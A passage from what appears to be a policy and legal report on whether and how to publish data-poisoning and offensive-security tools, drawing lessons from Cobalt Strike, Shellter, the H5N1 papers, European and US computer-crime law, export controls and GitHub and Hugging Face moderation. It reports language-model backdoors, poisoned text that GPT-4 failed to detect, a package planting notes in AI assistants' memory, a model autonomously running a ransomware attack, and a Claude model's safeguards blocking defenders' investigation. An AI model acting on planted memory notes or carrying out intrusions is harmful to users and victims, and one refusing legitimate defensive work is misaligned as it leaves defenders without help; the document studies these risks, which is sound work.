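Cobalt Strike is the best-known test of whether restricting a hacking tool's sale keeps it from criminals. Criminals stole older versions and "cracked" them, altering the software to run without a valid licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Some of the attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam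 and Iran using cracked copies.

In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run Cobalt Strike. In 2024 an international police operation flagged 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 of these went offline. Two years after the court order, Fortra announced in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80%.

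Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) is less encouraging. The company tracks the servers that control attack software, and Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the offensive-tool servers it found in 2025. The share fell from about two-thirds in 2024, partly because the company had started tracking more tools. Detections of Cobalt Strike itself fell only slightly.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Fortra counted unauthorised copies from 2023 onwards, while Recorded Future compared 2025 with 2024 and included servers run by legitimate testers. But Fortra has a commercial interest in good news and didn't explain in its announcement how it counted the copies. Criminals may also be switching to other software. RedGuard, an open-source tool, rose from about 2% to 5% of Recorded Future's detections in a year, though better tracking could explain some of that.

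Restricting sales failed much faster for Shellter Elite, a program that helps testers get their software past antivirus programs. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reports that the makers, who also vet their customers, released a new version on 16 April 2025. By the end of the month, criminals were using it to spread software that steals personal data. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* traced the abuse through licence information the tool left in the malware, and the dates suggested that all of it came from a single copy. The makers confirmed that a recent customer, a company, had leaked the software.

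The vendor identified the customer only after Elastic published its findings and sent it samples. The vendor complained that Elastic had known for months without telling it, and that only luck had stopped the same customer from receiving an even better version. Vetting customers made it possible to trace the leak, but only with help from the people who had seen the abuse.

Leaks like this aren't unusual. Only three of the 20 tools that Recorded Future detected most often in 2025 were fully closed commercial products, and two of those had leaked onto criminal forums. A poisoning tool that researchers give only to approved people may leak too. The researchers would be in a weaker position than Fortra, which had Microsoft's lawyers and several police forces to help it pursue the copies.

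### Hacking tools that run themselves

Traditional tools were also limited by the skill needed to use them. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that AI agents remove much of this barrier. Metasploit offers a fixed list of attacks and a person chooses the target, whereas an agent is given a general goal and works out the steps, so its user needs to know much less. The agent also improves whenever someone connects it to a better language model. One open-source research agent, cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around November 2025, and its makers could hardly have planned for that when they published it.

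Criminals have begun to use such agents. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation, as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Someone also used an open-source agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

Defenders have gained as well. Mozilla, which tested its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Happe and colleagues still expect attackers to gain more in the short term, because finding flaws now takes little effort but people have to check the reports and repair the software. Volunteers maintain much of the world's software and have far less time for this than Mozilla's staff.

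In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to attack and to repair the same 209 known flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repair, with 175 repairs to 161 attacks. In five further tests on software whose flaws weren't public, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three. In 92 of 524 checks on defenders' repairs, the original attack no longer worked but a different one did. The study measured what AI systems do alone, so it isn't evidence of how much they help a person.

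AI companies have responded with restricted sales too. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026, and Heldt and colleagues reached OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for cybersecurity work. This approach avoids the main weakness of Cobalt Strike's licensing, because customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy to crack. The company can also watch for abuse and cut off customers who misuse the model.

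These controls can hinder defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, staff wanted to investigate with a Claude model, but its safeguards blocked the work, so they used a freely downloadable model instead. Attackers can do the same, and Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models that run on a user's own computer performed competitively.

Some testers now doubt whether they should keep publishing their techniques. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack-simulation team, says in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that turning a published technique into a working attack used to take skill and time, which gave defenders a head start. A language model trained on the description can now do much of that work. He expects the most advanced techniques to move into private groups, and he accepts that newcomers will find it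 harder to learn. Defenders outside those groups would also lose the warning that publication gives them.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. In December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main results but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Researchers and health officials who needed those details would get them privately. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

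The plan for partial publication failed, in part because nobody had a workable system for deciding who should see the details. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February preferred full publication. The two teams then revised their papers to make it clearer that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had feared. The advisory board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both had appeared in full by the end of June.

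US policy has since focused on the research itself rather than the finished paper. In 2012 the government began requiring federal agencies to review the risky research they funded on flu and other pathogens, and in 2024 it issued a broader policy. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until a new policy replaced the 2024 one.

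Reviewing research before it starts works best when the research is expensive. A flu experiment needs a secure laboratory and usually a grant, so a funder can stop it. Happe and colleagues point out that hacking with a language model costs little to start, as does much poisoning research, including Li and colleagues' 30-cent backdoors. A review board could oversee university researchers but not an anonymous programmer. The failed plan for the flu papers is a more useful precedent because it shows that researchers who want to share dangerous details selectively need a system for doing so before they have a paper to publish.

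### Where the comparison with poisoning breaks down

Publishing a hacking tool can push a company to fix its software, which was part of why Delpy released Mimikatz. Microsoft later turned off WDigest by default. But CIO notes that an intruder with administrator's rights can turn it back on, and many organisations still use old versions of Windows. Cobalt Strike is even harder to patch against, because much of what it does after getting in uses ordinary network features. Poisoning, too, can be only partly fixed. A dataset's maintainers can add integrity checks, but no company can issue an update that makes models stop learning from false examples.

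Hacking tools are easier to recognise in use than poisoning tools, because some of a hacking tool's code usually ends up on the victim's computer. A poisoning toolkit stays on the attacker's computer, and only the altered data reaches the victim. That data may be enough to identify some poisoned pictures, as LightShed did with Nightshade's. But poisoned text can look like any other text, and GPT-4 missed nearly all of the poisoned text that Li and colleagues' agent wrote for one test.

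Testing is also harder. A penetration tester has a contract in which the client agrees to the attack, and the two sides can settle in advance which computers are off limits. A developer can give similar permission for its own training data, but if a tester puts poison on a public website, the crawlers of other companies that haven't agreed to the test may collect it too. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by only simulating their comments. A developer could run a more realistic test by having some websites show harmless, marked text only to its own crawler, then checking how much of that text reaches the training data.

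Defenders usually learn of a network attack sooner than they learn of data poisoning. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and antivirus companies collect new malware from their customers' computers every day, which gave Litvak millions of samples to search. Nobody has a comparable collection of poisoned training data. Months may pass before a model trains on a poisoned page, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for much longer. If criminals began using a published poisoning toolkit tomorrow, a study like Litvak's might not show it for years.

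The most important difference is how many people have everything they need for an attack except the tool. Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike help someone who is already inside a network, and criminals have well-known ways to get in, such as deceptive emails and stolen passwords. They also have a reliable way to make money from a successful attack. Someone with a poisoning toolkit usually has neither access to a developer's data nor an obvious buyer for the result, though people who supply datasets to developers already have access.

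CiteMET, the package that plants notes in the memory of people's AI assistants, resembles the hacking tools more closely than any research toolkit does. Marketers already had websites, readers and a reason to want favourable treatment from an assistant, so they needed only the idea and a little code. The history of hacking tools is therefore a better warning about simple products like CiteMET than about libraries of academic attacks.

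### Which of the old norms still work

The rule that testers need permission carries over and should be stricter for poisoning, since a poisoned page is hard to take back once crawlers have copied it. Private warnings before publication still make sense if someone can act on them.

Publishing a working attack to force a fix, as Delpy did, works only if the company can fix the flaw. It might be justified if the operator of an AI assistant ignored reports about planted notes, because the operator could change how the assistant's memory works. It makes little sense for a backdoor that nobody knows how to remove reliably, although other teams may still need the attack to test their detectors.

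Litvak's advice to make tools complicated is less useful now, because a coding agent can read a complicated tool and write a simpler version. His advice to make their output recognisable is still worth following. A poisoning toolkit could add a hidden mark to every dataset it produces unless the user turns this off. Skilled attackers would remove the mark, but many of the people in Litvak's study didn't delete the original author's text from the code they copied.

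Vetting recipients is still useful for attack tools that would mainly help dishonest dataset suppliers, even though copies may leak. Researchers could change each copy slightly differently so that they can trace a leaked one to the person who received it. They should also tell people where to report signs of abuse, so that they hear about it sooner than Shellter's makers, who waited months.

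## What limits do law and code-hosting platforms set?

European criminal law mostly allows people to write and publish poisoning tools for research, and to use them on systems whose owners agree. Using one on someone else's model without permission can be a crime, even if the person never breaks into a system. It is unclear whether this applies to people who alter only their own pictures or web pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. Export controls barely affect poisoning software, and code-hosting platforms allow most of it.

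### Writing and sharing a tool

The main international agreement is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which requires member countries to criminalize certain acts and covers attack tools in Article 6. The drafters argued at length about dual-use software, according to the explanatory report printed with the treaty in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Prosecutors could hardly ever prove a case if the article covered only programs made exclusively for crime, but guilt would depend on intent alone if it covered every program a criminal might use. The drafters settled on programs "designed or adapted primarily" for a computer crime, and also required a direct intent that someone use the program for one. Countries may opt out of most of the article.

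Britain has a law of this kind in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which the official legislation site lists under *Computer misuse offences*, and Germany has one in section 202c of its Criminal Code. Both carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison, although the German maximum was one year in 2009, according to the older text and the current one in LexMea's *§ 202c StGB*.

| Law | Which tools | What the person must intend or believe | Testing with permission |
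|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those made mainly for computer crime | Directly intends such use | Expressly exempt |
| UK, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends such use or, if supplying the tool, believes it is likely | No express exemption |
| Germany, section 202c | Those whose purpose is computer crime | Probably enough to expect such a crime and accept it | Allowed, according to the constitutional court |

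The British law is the riskiest for someone who publishes a tool openly, because a supplier can be guilty without wanting anyone to misuse the tool. Benjamin Delpy thought criminals were likely to use Mimikatz when he published its code, and in Britain that belief could have been evidence against him. Supplying a tool only to professional testers is much safer, even without an express exemption, because the crimes that section 3A refers to all involve unauthorised acts.

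German law protects publishers better, largely because of how the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) interpreted it in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). Three people had complained that section 202c exposed them to prosecution. One was a Berlin professor who gave his students security tools, including the network scanner nmap, and knew that a few students had misused them. Another managed a company that tested clients' networks, sometimes with malware from anonymous hacker forums. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer.

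The court refused to hear the complaints because the law didn't threaten any of the three complainants. It said a program's purpose depends on what its developer intended, and that this intent must also show in the program itself or in how the developer markets it. A program isn't covered just because it is useful, or even especially useful, for crime, so the law doesn't apply to dual-use tools like nmap. The forum malware probably did have a criminal purpose, but the company could still obtain it to test systems with their owners' consent.

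The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on how someone uses it. Germany's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, agreed that software rarely has one clear purpose. The ruling avoids part of this problem by relying on outward signs of the developer's intention, but researchers still have to trust prosecutors to interpret those signs correctly. In August 2026, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) complained that German computer-crime law still keeps well-meaning outsiders from looking for security flaws and reporting them.

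The government has been slow to change this. According to heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, a reform proposed in 2024 would have protected security researchers from the break-in offence but deliberately left section 202c unchanged, because preparing for a lawful act isn't a crime. The present governing parties also promised researchers legal certainty. heise's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency has called for protecting them from prosecution.

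### Is poisoning a computer crime?

Laws on attack tools apply to a poisoning tool only if poisoning is itself one of the crimes they list. Poisoning usually doesn't count as one such crime, unauthorised access. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that merely sending an email or a file to a computer isn't access, and that anyone may visit a public website. The German break-in offence requires getting past a security barrier, which an attacker doesn't have to do to post comments on other people's pages, as in the attack that Graf and colleagues simulated.

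Crimes of interference are a closer match. Article 4 of the convention covers damaging or altering computer data "without right", and the convention defines data broadly enough to include a model's parameters. But the developer's own training program alters the parameters, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the poisoner was responsible for the change and had no right to cause it.

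Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system by putting data into it. The drafters had in mind viruses that slow a computer and floods of email that block it. Poisoning that makes a model useless might qualify, but poisoning that makes a chatbot slightly prefer Boeing to Airbus probably would not, because the chatbot still works. The offence also requires intent to seriously hinder the system, which a propagandist may not have.

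British law is broader. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The person must know that the act is unauthorised but needn't have a particular computer in mind, so a poisoner can't use not knowing which company would collect the data as a defence. The maximum sentence is ten years.

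In Germany, computer sabotage can include entering data to harm someone, if the data processing is important to the victim. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) noted that the ban on tools also applies to preparing this crime. A prosecutor could therefore bring a case over a poisoning tool without showing that anyone meant to break into a computer system.

IBM's toolbox would be a poor target for such a prosecution, because it includes defences and IBM presents it as software for testing. TOAN leaves defences out, but its developer also describes it as a tool for research and education, so signs of criminal intent would be hard to find. Poison Fountain is at much greater risk, because its organisers have announced that they want to damage AI systems, which is the kind of outward sign the German court described. But a prosecutor would first have to show that feeding faulty code to a crawler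 is sabotage.

A researcher who poisons a model on their own computer commits none of these crimes. Poisoning one on someone else's system requires permission from a person entitled to give it. Li and colleagues attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on computers that belonged to OpenAI, so whether the researchers had permission would depend on the company's terms and any agreement they had with it.

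### Poisoning your own pictures and pages

An AI company's crawler collects pictures treated with Nightshade without the artist sending them. No court is known to have decided whether poisoning a model in this way can be a crime. Stuff says only that the legal position of individual poisoners is "less clear" than that of developers, whom the EU's AI Act requires to guard against poisoning, and that British or American computer-crime laws may apply.

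In Britain, much would depend on whether the artist's act was unauthorised. The nearest precedent is probably *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who sent his former employer some five million emails. He argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court agreed, but held that this consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the company's system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a company that sends out crawlers consents to receiving web pages, but not pages designed to damage its model.

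The artist can reasonably reply that Lennon pushed his messages into a company's system, whereas the AI company chose to fetch the picture and could have asked first, checked the file or left it alone. This argument is stronger if the artist labels the picture or the website's operator tells crawlers to stay away, because a company that ignores a warning has a weak claim that it was deceived. But the artist can't easily claim that the crawler was trespassing. The Council of Europe's report says that people who run public websites implicitly agree to visits, and that using bots to retrieve information isn't unlawful in itself.

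In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which has separate offences for unauthorised access and for damage. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren* in 2021. Before then, many courts had treated breaking a website's terms of service as exceeding authorised access. Now, misusing a site that a person may lawfully visit isn't enough for the access offence, which helps anyone accused of posting poisoned data in an open forum.

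*Van Buren* doesn't settle how the damage offence applies to data poisoning. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that poisoning a system through its feedback channel, as Twitter users did to Microsoft's Tay, is "very likely" damage because it impairs the system's integrity or availability. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) discusses an attack on a healthcare dataset that changed the drug doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%, and says only that this could plausibly violate the CFAA.

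The same paper suggests that prosecutors could treat a subtly altered image, such as one submitted to a bank's system, as harmful code that the attacker "transmitted". The theory is harder to apply to a picture on an artist's own page, since the artist's server sends it only when a crawler requests it. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the artist meant to cause the damage. Nightshade's makers deny that they want to break models, but the tool deters companies because it can break them.

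Poison Fountain's participants would have more trouble with this question of intent, because the faulty code is useful to a website owner only if a crawler takes it. An owner who uses the Discourse plugin and tells crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages is in a better position, because they can say that the poison reaches only crawlers that ignore the instruction.

Poisoning can also breach a contract. Stuff says interference with a model would probably break AI companies' terms of service. Those terms apply to someone who accepted them before feeding false ratings into a chatbot, but not to an artist who never signed up for the company's product. Someone who sells a developer a poisoned dataset is in the weakest position, because the buyer agreed to receive data that matched its description, and deceiving a customer for money can be fraud regardless of computer law.

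*Data Leverage* (2020), which studies how the public can use its data to pressure technology companies, called it a critical challenge to decide when people may poison their own data. It also points out that poisoned data works like a data strike, in which people withhold their data, if the company can detect and delete it. An artist who openly labels poisoned pictures is doing something similar. Prosecutors would find it hard to show that the artist intended to damage a model, because the developer could use the labels to leave those pictures out.

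### Export controls on intrusion software

Some countries also restrict sending hacking tools abroad. About 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013, they added "intrusion software" to its list to stop companies selling spying tools to repressive regimes. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers, large software vendors and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) objected because they feared they would need a licence before telling a foreign colleague about a flaw.

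The United States declined to apply the change as written, and the members later narrowed it. Since 2017 the controls have exempted information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. EU Regulation 2021/821 uses the same basic definition, and Happe and colleagues say it too has drawn criticism for hindering routine security research.

A poisoning library doesn't fit the definition of intrusion software. Such software has to evade a computer's monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat its protective measures. It must also extract or change data on the computer, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls apply mainly to systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, not to the software itself. IBM's toolbox changes pictures on its user's own computer, and the result is a dataset rather than a program. A clean-label attack may get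 past a filter for training data, but such a filter checks examples rather than monitoring the computer's activity.

A product based on the backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program would be a harder case. If that program were intrusion software, a regulator might decide that the product was specially designed to deliver it. The poisoned text alone would still be hard to classify as a delivery system.

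Even then, the controls generally exempt software that anyone can download and share. Open release therefore has a legal advantage over gated release. Researchers who approve each user and forbid sharing lose the exemption, and may need a licence to send a controlled tool abroad. This matters little for ordinary poisoning toolkits, but researchers who restrict access to a tool that delivers malware should check whether they need a licence before approving a foreign colleague.

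### What hosting platforms allow

Platforms can act much faster than courts, and on weaker grounds. In March 2021 a security researcher posted working code on GitHub that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a fix about a week earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it and attackers were already breaking in. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down within hours. Many security researchers were angry, partly because GitHub hosted plenty of attack code for other companies' products.

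GitHub then asked users to comment on new rules and adopted them that June. The rules expressly allowed dual-use security tools and research on flaws, malware and attack code, but banned using GitHub to support ongoing unlawful attacks that were causing technical harm. If attackers were widely abusing a project, GitHub could restrict access to it, for example by requiring visitors to log in, and remove it as a last resort. The owner could appeal. Critics had won clearer limits on GitHub's power, but GitHub could still have removed the Exchange code under these rules.

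Poisoning toolkits easily meet this standard. The exception for attacks under way would seldom affect them, because a poisoning attack may go unnoticed for months. The rules also defined technical harm with examples such as downtime, lost data and physical damage, and a model that gives worse answers isn't clearly any of these. GitHub could therefore have trouble using this rule against Poison Fountain's code, even though the project's stated purpose is to do damage.

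Hugging Face faces a different problem because it hosts finished models and datasets as well as code. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber made in 2022 by training an open language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. He let it post over 30,000 messages there and put the model on Hugging Face. Three days later, the company's chief executive offered to keep it online if he added warnings and disabled the features that let beginners run it with a click. Staff eventually blocked all access. The company had no content policy for such a case at the time.

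GPT-4chan wasn't a poisoned model, since its maker chose the data and said so. But the first offer shows that a platform has options besides leaving something up or deleting it. For a dataset made to test detectors, Hugging Face can let the uploader approve each person who requests access, and a prominent warning would keep developers from training on it by mistake. Gorwa and Veale describe such gating, licences and automatic checks as methods the industry was still working out without clear legal guidance.

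None of these methods catches someone who hides the fact that their data is poisoned. Hugging Face scans uploads for harmful code, but a dataset of false answers contains none. The company would probably have to rely on users to notice and report something odd.

The package registries npm and PyPI, from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software, are mainly concerned with packages that harm the people who install them. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so both registries remove packages that steal passwords or otherwise attack the installer. Poisoning tools don't do this. PyPI has hosted TOAN, and npm has hosted the marketing tool CiteMET. CiteMET does what the website owner who installs it expects, but it affects the site's visitors, and a check for harm to the installer doesn't protect them.
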